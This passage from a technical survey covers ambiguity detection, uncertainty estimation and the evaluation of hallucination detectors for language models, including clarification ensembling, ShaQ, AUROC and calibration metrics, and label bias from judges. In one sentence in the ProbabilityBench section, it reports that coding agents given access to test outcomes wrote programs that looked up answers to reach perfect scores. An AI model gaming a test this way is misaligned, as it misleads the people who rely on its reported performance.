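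An ensemble compares several models' answers to one question, whereas this method compares one model's answers to several versions of the question. When Hou and colleagues imitated an ensemble by varying the examples in the prompt, the resulting estimate of input uncertainty detected ambiguity barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.536.

### How well clarification ensembling works

Hou and colleagues tested their method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 as the answering model. The part of the entropy attributed to the question separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 0.07 either way, much smaller than the gap.

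GPT-4 wrote those clarifications. AUROC rose to 0.898 with the dataset's human-written clarifications, so the hard part seems to be finding the possible readings of a question. For example, one question is about the lowest number on the FM dial, and a clarifier has to detect that the answer depends on the country. On a second dataset, built to have obvious ambiguities in its instructions, GPT-3.5's clarifications were enough for an AUROC of 0.813.

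Total entropy also helped detect wrong answers, with a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on both Natural Questions (0.723 vs. 0.638) and school maths (0.897 vs. 0.882).

Later tests have been less favourable. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.607 for clarification ensembling on AmbigQA with GPT-4. On AmbiEnt, whose tasks involve judging whether one ambiguous sentence follows from another, the AUROC was 0.554 with GPT-5.4 mini. The result probably depends heavily on how the clarifier works.

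### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Tang and colleagues define world ambiguity as the number of correct answers a question allows, and model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can give. The Jungle Book question has a world ambiguity of two. If a model has learned only the 2016 cast, its model ambiguity is one.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates the set of answers behind the second number by going from an answer to a clarification and back.

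1. The model lists all plausible answers to the original question. It does this six times, and software merges the lists.
2. For each listed answer, the model writes a clarified question that should have that answer.
3. The model answers each clarified question ten times in fresh runs.
4. CircleClar keeps a listed answer if it is the most common reply and appears in at least six of the ten runs.

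Suppose the lists contain Holloway, Johansson and Cabot. The model writes a clarified question for each name, specifying the 1967 film for Holloway and the 2016 film for Johansson, and gives the same two names when it answers those questions. For Cabot it also writes a question about the snake in the 1967 film, but it then answers "Holloway" nine times out of ten, so CircleClar drops Cabot and keeps the other two. This takes 6 + 3 + 30 = 39 runs, plus calls to compare answers by meaning.

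Tang and colleagues tested four models on AmbigQA, on a cleaned version of it, and on AMBROSIA, a set of ambiguous requests for database queries. They scored each estimated set by F1, which rewards finding the right answers and penalises extra ones. CircleClar had the best average F1 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

CircleClar's advantage was largest with weaker models. With GPT-5.4-mini on the cleaned questions, it scored 74.1, while clarification ensembling, adapted to produce a set of answers, scored 63.9. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, CircleClar wasn't best on any dataset, and on the cleaned questions it scored 68.9 while ensembling scored 77.9. CircleClar's check mainly removes false candidates, and stronger models propose fewer of them.

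The comparison favours ensembling because Tang and colleagues tuned its cut-off separately for each combination to get the best F1. It also favours CircleClar, because they decided which answers a model "knows" with a stricter version of CircleClar's own test, applied to the dataset's clarifications.

The cleaned version has only 100 questions, but building it exposed errors in AmbigQA's labels. One question labeled ambiguous, about when and where the Winter Olympics began, is clear but has two parts. Another is about the latest iPhone software, and annotators had created extra "readings" by inserting past years. Such labels make a good ambiguity detector look worse in any test that relies on AmbigQA.

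### Choosing to answer, clarify or abstain

The model should abstain if CircleClar keeps no answers, give the answer if it keeps one, and ask the user for clarification if it keeps two or more.

Tang and colleagues compared this rule with prompting the model to choose an action directly. CircleClar had the highest accuracy averaged over the three actions. Explaining the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from building the set of answers first.

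CircleClar can be right to ask for clarification even when the answers it keeps are wrong. If it keeps two false names, it asks the user to clarify, and the user may then choose between two wrong answers. When the evaluation also required the answers to be right, CircleClar generally led on the cleaned questions, but results on the original AmbigQA were mixed.

The most serious limit is that the rule can't detect ambiguity that comes from a reading the model hasn't learned. A model that has learned only the 2016 cast will answer "Scarlett Johansson" without a warning, even though the user may mean a different version.

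Hou and colleagues allow one model to write the clarifications and another to answer them, so a stronger model or a film database could supply the missing interpretation. The answering model might still say "Johansson" for both films, so the software would have to treat the list of clarifications itself as a warning.

CircleClar can also miss a reading that the model can answer correctly. A model may give the right answer when the question names the 1967 film but leave that film out when it lists answers. CircleClar can keep a false answer too, because a model that consistently gives the wrong answer, Cabot, for the 1967 film will return to it every time.

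The rule counts readings without considering how likely each one is, so the software would ask whether the user means a film that almost no one has in mind. When the answers are short, giving all of them is often better than asking. The software could reply that Holloway voiced the snake in 1967 and Johansson in 2016, which answers the question whichever of the two films the user meant.

### Finding the unclear words

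The methods so far can flag a whole question, but a user with a long request also needs to know which part to change. Lee and colleagues' ShaQ divides the share of the entropy attributed to the question among its unclear phrases.

It uses language models in four roles. The first finds the ambiguous phrases, the second writes possible meanings for each, the third answers the question under every combination of meanings, and the fourth groups the answers. The value of clarifying a set of phrases S is the average drop in entropy:

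v(S) = H(answer) − average H(answer | meanings of the phrases in S).

Phrases can interact, so the drop from clarifying one may depend on which others are already clear. ShaQ handles this with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. A phrase's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of clarifying the phrases.

In the paper's example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went to make a deposit. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverside. If all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, the entropy of the answer is 0.81 bits.

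| Order of clarification | Contribution of "the man" | Contribution of "the bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Man first, then bank | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Bank first, then man | 0.50 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.41 bits | 0.41 bits |

The two averages add up to the total of 0.81 bits, apart from rounding. A simpler method would measure each phrase's contribution only after the other was clear. That would give each phrase 0.50 bits, or 1 bit altogether, which is more than the 0.81 bits in the question.

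ShaQ detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.658 on AmbigQA, while clarification ensembling scored 0.607. The gap was much wider on AmbiEnt, at 0.777 compared with 0.554. ShaQ's small lead on AmbigQA reversed when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and grouped the answers, with ensembling at 0.646 and ShaQ at 0.636.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the extra detail helps someone rewrite a question. A language model stood in for real users and revised AmbigQA questions using each method's feedback. ShaQ's feedback led to the shortest edits, 5.5 words on average, compared with 6.5 for semantic entropy and 6.8 for clarification ensembling. It also reduced entropy the most, but only by 0.039, or about 10%. However, the researchers chose some of the questions because ShaQ had scored them highly.

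The clinical test used MediTOD, a set of simulated medical interviews in which doctors play both parts. In one, the patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", and ShaQ marked the phrase as ambiguous because it could mean infected or bloodstained phlegm. The doctor then asked about blood. In another, ShaQ marked a statement about when someone first noticed a fever, and the patient then said the fever had lasted several days.

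A doctor would want to clarify these details, but they are selected examples, so they don't show how many important ambiguities ShaQ missed or how often it marked a harmless phrase. The computation also grows quickly with the number of phrases. If each phrase has two meanings, two phrases give four combinations to answer, and five phrases give 32.

### Adjusting an uncertainty score for ambiguity

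An ambiguity detector can also help detect wrong answers. Uncertainty is weaker evidence of error when a question has several valid answers, so Staliūnaitė and colleagues first predict the chance that a question is ambiguous and then use that prediction to interpret the uncertainty score.

In their main design, one small network learns to predict errors on clear questions and another learns to do so on ambiguous ones. If â is the predicted chance of ambiguity, the combined estimate is

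error score = (1 − â) × score for clear questions + â × score for ambiguous questions.

Suppose a semantic entropy of 1 bit gives an error score of 0.8 on clear questions and 0.4 on ambiguous ones. If â is 0.75, the combined score is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. A second design uses one error predictor and adjusts its output by an amount proportional to â.

The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of the main design with Qwen3 14B. "True labels" means the researchers replaced the prediction with the dataset's own ambiguity label.

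| Uncertainty score | AmbigQA: alone | AmbigQA: predicted ambiguity | AmbigQA: true labels | TriviaQA: alone | TriviaQA: predicted ambiguity | TriviaQA: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Energy | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.460 | 0.754 | 0.778 | 0.757 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.752 |
| All six scores tested | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

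Some individual scores gained more than 10 points (0.10), including Semantic Energy on AmbigQA and semantic entropy on TriviaQA. The gain was under two points when the error predictor already used all six scores.

Surprisingly, predicted ambiguity often helped more than the true labels. On TriviaQA, it raised the PRR of a score based on iterative prompting from 0.204 to 0.568, while the true labels lowered it slightly to 0.196. Ambiguity alone is unlikely to account for all the gains. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The ambiguity predictor may also be detecting other signs of error, which would explain why it helped weak scores so much and added little to the full set.

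On AmbigQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B predicted ambiguity much better than its uncertainty scores did. A classifier using the final layer predicted the ambiguity label with an AUROC of 0.71, and one using a middle layer reached 0.73, compared with about 0.54 for the uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, where a language model had written the ambiguity labels, the hidden states did no better than the scores, at 0.54–0.56.

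An operator would need questions labelled for ambiguity to train this system. The published gains may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final results. For the Pac-Man question, their second design cut the predicted chance of error from 73.8% to almost zero. That removes a false alarm but doesn't tell the user that "levels" has two meanings.

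### Checking whether the supplied text is sufficient

Even when a question is clear, the text retrieved for the model may not contain the answer. Layer-wise usable information looks for this problem in the model's hidden states. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to read the question and the text and classify the text as sufficient or insufficient.

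A text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a cast list that wrongly names Cabot would count as sufficient. The rater therefore doesn't need a reference answer, but it also can't catch errors in the documents.

The definition treats ambiguity in two ways. When the question is which sport Mia plays, Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, because it answers the question for either Mia. But they call "Ali lives in Paris" insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. By the reasoning in the Mia example, a text with both Jungle Book casts is sufficient, even though the software still has to ask which film the user meant.

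The best rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer scored 81%, but a live system doesn't have a reference answer.

Standard tests often supply too little information. On Musique, whose questions require several linked facts, the rater labeled 55.4% of the texts insufficient. Supplying a text also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without a text and 52% with one. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%.

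Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because leading models were still right on 35–62% of those questions. Joren and colleagues think the models had mostly learned these answers in training. In other cases, a model combined part of the text with its own knowledge, guessed a yes-or-no answer, or happened to choose the intended reading of an ambiguous question.

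They therefore used a logistic regression to predict errors from the rater's verdict and the model's confidence in its answer. The system abstained when the predicted risk of error was too high. They used a smaller, cheaper rater for this, which had scored 88% on the labelled cases.

Adding the rater's verdict to confidence raised the share of the models' answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and dataset. The largest gain, more than 10%, came from Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk. The verdict gave no improvement on Musique, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly.

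## How should a detector's accuracy be measured?

Most of the results so far are AUROC or prediction rejection ratio (PRR) figures, which measure how well a detector ranks answers, but an operator also has to pick a threshold and deal with false alarms. Every measure also depends on labels marking each test answer as right or wrong, and these labels are often mistaken.

### What AUROC leaves out

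AUROC is still the usual choice. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses it as the primary measure. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it for those reasons, since that share differs across their six datasets.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every error that a model repeats confidently. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Ninety of the wrong answers vary between samples, and the detector scores them all above every right answer. The model repeats the other ten with full confidence. If it is just as confident in its right answers, those ten tie with them. If it is less confident in its right answers, the ten score below all of them.

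| Measure | Ten errors tie with right answers | Ten errors score below right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| PRR | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Errors caught with no false alarms | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Confident repeated errors caught | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Error rate in the most trusted 100 answers | about 1% | 10% |

In both versions, any threshold low enough to catch one of the ten also flags all 900 right answers.

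Because easy cases dominate AUROC, Chen and colleagues propose measuring recall, the share of errors caught, at a threshold that flags fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This suits a system whose users won't tolerate false alarms, but in the example recall would be 90%, which would not show whether the missed errors were the most confident ones. Measuring it also takes thousands of right answers, because one false alarm in 900 is already 0.11%. Their simpler suggestion, computing AUROC only on the answers with the lowest uncertainty, works better here. On the 910 lowest-scoring answers, AUROC is 0.5 in the first version and 0 in the second.

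### The gain from withholding answers

PRR comes from a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the software rejects more and more of the most suspect ones. Kang and colleagues define the ratio from the area under that curve:

PRR = (area for the detector − area for random rejection) / (area for ideal rejection − area for random rejection).

In the second version of the example, the ten confident errors are the last answers the software would reject. They lower the accuracy of the remaining answers all along the curve, so PRR falls to 0.42 while AUROC stays at 0.90.

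The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about real detectors. On TriviaQA answers from GPT-4o mini, Kang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.813 for semantic entropy and 0.779 for a check that used Google searches, but a PRR of 0.673 for both.

PRR still averages over every rejection rate, although an operator will use only one. A risk–coverage curve instead plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, the share of answers accepted, with the most trusted accepted first. In the second version of the example, the error rate is 100% at 1% coverage, 10% at 10% coverage and 1.1% at 91% coverage, so the confident errors are obvious at the left end of the curve.

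Staliūnaitė and colleagues draw separate curves for ambiguous and clear questions, so that a good result on one type can't hide a bad result on the other. Their correction for ambiguity improved results on both types, with the largest gains among the answers the detector rated most reliable.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a 20% chance of error, about 20% are wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, ten of them in *HalluScan* (2026), and computes

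ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 200 answers, of which 140 are right, and 60% confidence in 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in the first bin and equals it in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is (200/300) × 0.2 ≈ 0.13.

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. Halving every predicted chance of error leaves AUROC unchanged but makes a calibrated detector understate the risk by half. Conversely, if 5% of answers are wrong, a detector that reports a 5% risk for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

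Many raw scores, such as semantic entropy, aren't probabilities. Kang and colleagues describe several ways to map them onto a scale from 0 to 1. Some fit a curve to labelled answers, and their output can reasonably serve as a probability. Others only stretch or shrink the range, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% probability.

### How rare errors lower precision

Once an operator has set a threshold, the practical question is how many of the flags are correct. This share is the detector's precision, and it depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

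precision = recall × error rate / [recall × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)].

Take a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers wrong | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Precision | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% | 18% |
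| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% | 0.2% |

The detector has the same recall and false alarm rate in every row. But when 1% of answers are wrong, it raises about 12 false alarms for each real error it catches. For half the flags to be correct at that error rate, the detector could flag no more than 0.8% of right answers.

Test sets often have an error rate like the one in the first row. Four of the six datasets in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's benchmark are split evenly between right and wrong answers. An even split gives a small test plenty of errors, but precision measured on it is a poor guide to precision on a model that is wrong 5% of the time, as Gemini 4 Carbon was on the Artificial Analysis quiz. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of right answers left unflagged, doesn't solve this problem, since it is 0.85 in all three rows.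 *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that this measure can overstate clinical usefulness for the same reason.

Some researchers report the area under the precision–recall curve instead. This area depends on the error rate. Random scoring gives a value equal to the share of errors, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing that share. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, one detector had an area of 0.73, which was worse than random because 76.5% of the answers were hallucinated. Its AUROC of 0.37 was also worse than random. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports an area of only 0.362 for finding the first token of each hallucinated passage,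 but this was 15 times the random level because such tokens made up 2.4% of the data.

### Labels based on shared words

Experts can rarely label thousands of answers by hand, so software usually compares each answer with a short reference answer. A common tool is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Researchers often label an answer wrong if it scores below 0.3.

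Suppose the reference answer is "Sterling Holloway". The correct answer "The actor who provided the voice of Kaa in the 1967 film was Sterling Holloway" scores about 0.24, because most of its words aren't in the reference. The wrong answer "Sterling Hayden" scores 0.5. The rule therefore labels the correct answer as a hallucination and the wrong one as correct.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o mini labelled wrong. The researchers picked many of these answers because ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed about them, so both tools should do better on ordinary answers.

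The choice of labels also changed which detector looked best. The table gives AUROC for Mistral's answers to the Google queries in NQ-Open. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are calculated from hidden states.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
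| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity's score falls by 31% from its starting value. Janiak and colleagues report the fall as 45.9% because they divide by the lower figure. The effect depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy's average over three datasets barely changed, from 0.751 to 0.760.

### When the detector and the labels share a bias

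Label errors distort a comparison of detection methods most when they are related to the detector's scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors make some methods look better than they are, however large the test, while unrelated errors make differences between methods harder to see without favouring any of them.

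Answer length is the clearest case. ROUGE gives long answers low scores, and many detectors also rate long answers as more likely to be wrong, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to whether the answers are correct. Janiak and colleagues showed this by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Four repetitions added no information but raised a detector's AUROC, measured against ROUGE labels, from 0.852 to 0.964.

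Findings conflict on whether length is also a real sign of error. When judges labeled the answers, Santilli and colleagues found that plain length ranked last among the methods they tested. Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Differences in prompts and models may explain the conflict. Either way, a new detector should have to outperform a simple word count.

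Random label errors are less harmful, but not harmless. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the effect of flipping each label with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If 10% of labels are flipped in a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the same noise lowers it to about 0.59, because about two-thirds of the answers labelled wrong are then right.

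### How reliable are LLM judges?

A language model that compares an answer with the reference can recognise a paraphrase, and its verdicts usually match human labels much better than ROUGE does. It still makes mistakes, often mostly of one kind. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels on 1,853 TruthfulQA answers and found 95.3% agreement. GPT-5 mini accepted only four of 873 wrong answers but rejected 83 of 980 right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

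Like a detector, a judge with that accuracy can still reject more right answers than wrong ones when errors are rare. If GPT-5 mini labelled 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, it would reject about 80 right answers along with the 50 wrong ones. More than 60% of the answers it labelled hallucinations would be correct.

The judge's instructions matter as well as the choice of judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answers that the reference fully supports from answers that are factually correct. For example, the answer "Sterling Holloway, who also voiced Winnie the Pooh" is true, but a reference that gives only the name doesn't support the second half, so a judge told to reject unsupported claims will call the answer a hallucination.

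One study tested seven judges on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed strongly. No automatic method agreed with the human labels nearly as well. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge about factual correctness instead of support improved agreement and led to fewer wrongly rejected answers. Using a stronger judge didn't reliably remove the bias.

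A judge can also share a bias with the detector. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that detectors based on language models were overrated when another language model supplied the labels.

Answers can be labelled in many ways, so researchers can choose one that favours their own method, even unintentionally. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this choice could improve a detector's ranking. When they averaged over several judges, perplexity was among the three best detectors in 12.5% of tests. When they used the labelling rule most favourable to perplexity in each test, it was among the top three in 44.4%. They recommend averaging results over several judges and prompts, and estimate that using four judges roughly halves the random variation. Code and some maths answers don't need a judge because software can check them exactly.

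Judges also need a rule for grading refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026) groups it with correct answers. Giving refusals high uncertainty scores therefore raises a detector's measured accuracy under the first rule and lowers it under the second.

### What counts as correct for an ambiguous question?

A judge needs a marking rule to decide which answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is right. The table shows the same replies marked under four different rules.

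| Reply | Matches a reference that lists only Johansson | Any valid answer | All valid answers | Request for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Scarlett Johansson" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Holloway in 1967, Johansson in 2016" | Right, if the judge accepts extra detail | Right | Right | Wrong under a strict rule |
| "Which film?" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

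The answer "Sterling Holloway" counts as an error in three columns and as correct in one, so giving it a low uncertainty score can lower or raise a detector's measured accuracy, depending on the column.

Accepting any valid answer tests whether the model has stated a falsehood. This suits a quiz, but it marks an answer correct even when the user meant the other film. Requiring all valid answers tests how complete the model's knowledge is. Requiring the model to ask for clarification is closest to what a careful assistant should do when the choice matters, though it is too strict if a short reply could cover both films. Since each rule measures something different, the safest practice is to report results for clear and ambiguous questions separately and name the rule used.

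Many ordinary benchmarks unintentionally use the rule in the first column. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) examined the problem in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, named after a real test question that doesn't specify the championship or year. GPT-4o answered "Leicester City", but the reference answer was "Manchester City". Another question asked who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini 2.5 Flash named Wagner, who wrote the second, but the only reference answer was Mendelssohn.

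They estimate that 16% of TriviaQA questions and more than half of those in FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions, are underspecified. To test the effect on scores, they had a language model rewrite the underspecified questions to fit the reference answers. GPT-4o's word-overlap score on the TriviaQA questions rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, while Gemini's fell slightly, from 76.0% to 74.4%. The rewriter saw the reference answers, so these results show the most that better wording could achieve.

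The 16% is a rough estimate because it comes from a classifier that was right on 71% of one labelled set and 77% of another. The true share of unclear questions could be much lower or much higher. Staliūnaitė and colleagues labelled TriviaQA by a similar procedure and cite the same 16%. But their model was right on 75.9% of the questions labelled clear, 67.5% of those labelled underspecified and 71.9% overall, which implies that nearly half the questions were labelled underspecified.

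Even a 16% share of underspecified questions could distort a test of a strong model. If 160 of 1,000 questions are underspecified and the model answers a quarter of them under a reading the reference omits, 40 acceptable answers would be marked wrong. If the model also gets 5% of the 840 clear questions wrong, it makes 42 real errors. Almost half of the answers the detector is supposed to catch would then be acceptable.

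### Thresholds tuned on the test answers

A threshold chosen on the same answers used for the final result will fit chance patterns in those answers as well as real ones. Valjakka and colleagues therefore report two sets of results for their word-overlap rules. One uses the threshold that best fits all the answers, which they treat as an optimistic upper limit. For the other, they divide the answers into three parts and label each part with a threshold chosen on the other two. *HalluScan* sets its threshold on a separate validation set, whereas Chauhan's DECK grid used thresholds fitted to its own test questions.

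AUROC needs no threshold, but researchers can still inflate it by trying many settings and reporting only the best score. On a test with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a useless detector scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 20 independent useless detectors would score around 0.58.

Chen and colleagues compare such tuning to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. They want researchers to report performance across the full range of a setting, such as the sampling temperature, and to summarise it as an area under the curve. The full curve is useful because an operator may not be free to choose the temperature. The area is less useful because it counts results at temperature zero, where every sample is the same and consistency scores have to fail, which is irrelevant to an operator who samples at 0.7.

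### Surface cues and new domains

A detector can also do well on a separate test set by learning how the set's makers wrote it. A simple comparison of wording explained 81% of the variation in the methods' AUROC in the four of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's datasets that supply prewritten answers, but 8% in the two where models wrote their own. The best probes still reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, one of these two, so the problem doesn't invalidate every good result.

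Tests of ambiguity detection have a similar weakness. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that ambiguous questions and their clarified versions differ systematically in wording. The clarified Jungle Book question is longer and contains a year, so a detector might learn that questions with dates are clear. Adding detail to the ambiguous version that doesn't settle its meaning can reduce this problem, as in "Who voiced Kaa, the snake, in Disney's film The Jungle Book?" Goloburda and colleagues' matched triplets come closer to controlling for wording, since they remove one key detail and leave the rest of the question unchanged.

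An average over many subjects can hide a failure in one of them. *HALP* (2026) tested probes that predict hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. Across eight areas of application, one probe's AUROC ranged from 0.456 to 0.863. The lowest figure, which is worse than chance, came from the area where the model hallucinated most, on 46.9% of questions. Accuracy can also vary with input length. Every detector in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* did worse on long contexts.

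### ProbabilityBench

Ordinary tests can't show whether a particular confidence figure is right. If a model assigns 70% confidence to an answer that turns out to be correct, the true chance might have been 70% or 99%. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions for MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗ from Wikipedia counts. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for estimates in *ProbabilityBench* by building simulated worlds where they can calculate the exact probability.

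The three worlds concern whether a journal or conference accepts a paper, whether a company defaults on its debts, and whether an AI worker has leaked a secret. Each world has hidden facts and a fixed rule that turns them into a yes-or-no outcome. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the facts. To get the true probability of "yes", the researchers take all the hidden situations that fit the memo and divide the total probability of those that lead to "yes" by the total probability of them all.

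In the last of these, the secret is one of 26 letters, and half the time the worker hides it at a fixed position in a 16-letter file identifier. Suppose the memo shows that the secret is one of the eight letters a to h, and the identifier has one of those letters at that position. A leak always produces such a match, while a random identifier does so with probability 8/26. The chance of a leak is therefore 1/(1 + 8/26) = 26/34, or about 76%.

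Dai and colleagues score a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the true ones, the measure Tomov and colleagues used for knowledge uncertainty. This measure can reveal poor forecasts that calibration misses. About 24% of papers are accepted in the peer-review world, so a model that answers "24%" to every memo is calibrated overall, but its divergence is well above zero because it ignores the memo's contents.

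They tested 16 models, half ordinary generative models and half "decision models" of the kind that other researchers have tried as cheap judges. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the most accurate in the other two worlds. Decision models usually offered the best accuracy for their price. More examples didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence on peer review more than doubled, from 0.199 to 0.411, as the number of examples rose from zero to 50.

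The benchmark also tests the measures themselves. Multicalibration error is the largest gap between predicted and observed rates across many subgroups. A forecaster that reports the exact true probabilities has a true error of zero, but its error estimated from sampled outcomes was above zero at every sample size tested. For example, if ten cases each have a 70% chance of being positive, six or eight will often turn out positive, and the measure selects the largest of many such chance gaps. A small calibration error in a real test may therefore be no larger than a perfect forecaster's.

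Another experiment gave coding agents access to the test outcomes. Some of the programs they wrote achieved perfect accuracy, which is impossible from the memos alone. These programs often looked up the answers. Their predictions fell below the best achievable accuracy when scored against the true probabilities. An ordinary benchmark has no such known limit, so people might not question a perfect score there.

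ProbabilityBench uses memos written from fixed templates, and each question has only two possible outcomes. It measures how well models forecast uncertain events from partial information, not how well they recall facts. A model could do well on all three worlds and still assign 99% confidence to a wrong answer, such as that Sebastian Cabot voiced the snake.

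## What must be shown before a detector is relied on in medicine and other high-stakes work?

A hospital or law firm that wants to use a detector needs to know how it performs on the questions its own staff ask. Most published tests use quiz questions, maths problems or short passages, and professional questions leave out different details from these. Staff may also work differently once the detector starts flagging answers.

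### Questions about patient records

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, tested a detector on questions about patient records. An epidemiologist types a question in English, and a language model turns it into SQL, a database query language. Software runs the query on the records and puts the result into words. A query that answers the wrong question returns a plausible number, without the error message that faulty syntax would produce.

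One of their examples is "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" "Over 18" could refer to the patient's age now or at diagnosis, and the diagnosis could be the first one or any. Each reading needs a different query and may give a different count.

Their method, CLUES, has four steps.

1. A language model writes several interpretations of the question.
2. The answering model writes three queries for each interpretation, and software runs them.
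3. Another model rates how similar the interpretations are to one another, and how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1.
4. Software computes an ambiguity score, which rises as the interpretations differ, and an instability score, which is meant to rise as the answers vary for a fixed interpretation.

Clarification ensembling splits uncertainty in a similar way, but it sorts answers into separate groups. CLUES uses degrees of similarity, and with these, subtracting the ambiguity score from the total gave a negative instability in 60% of the clinical tests. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi therefore remove the influence of the interpretations before they compute any entropy:

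S = W_RR − W_RI (W_II + εI)⁻¹ W_IR.

W_RR holds the similarities among the answers and W_II those among the interpretations. W_IR records which interpretation each answer came from, and W_RI is its transpose. The term εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.001, ensures that the inverse exists. The remainder, S, should contain only the similarity among answers that the interpretations don't explain, and its entropy is the instability score.

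The table compares this score with the plain spread of the answers, which ignores interpretations. It gives AUROC for predicting failures, pooled over five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on time or place.

| Test | Plain spread | Instability score |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, interpretations supplied | 0.550 | 0.627 |
| SituatedQA, interpretations supplied | 0.567 | 0.641 |
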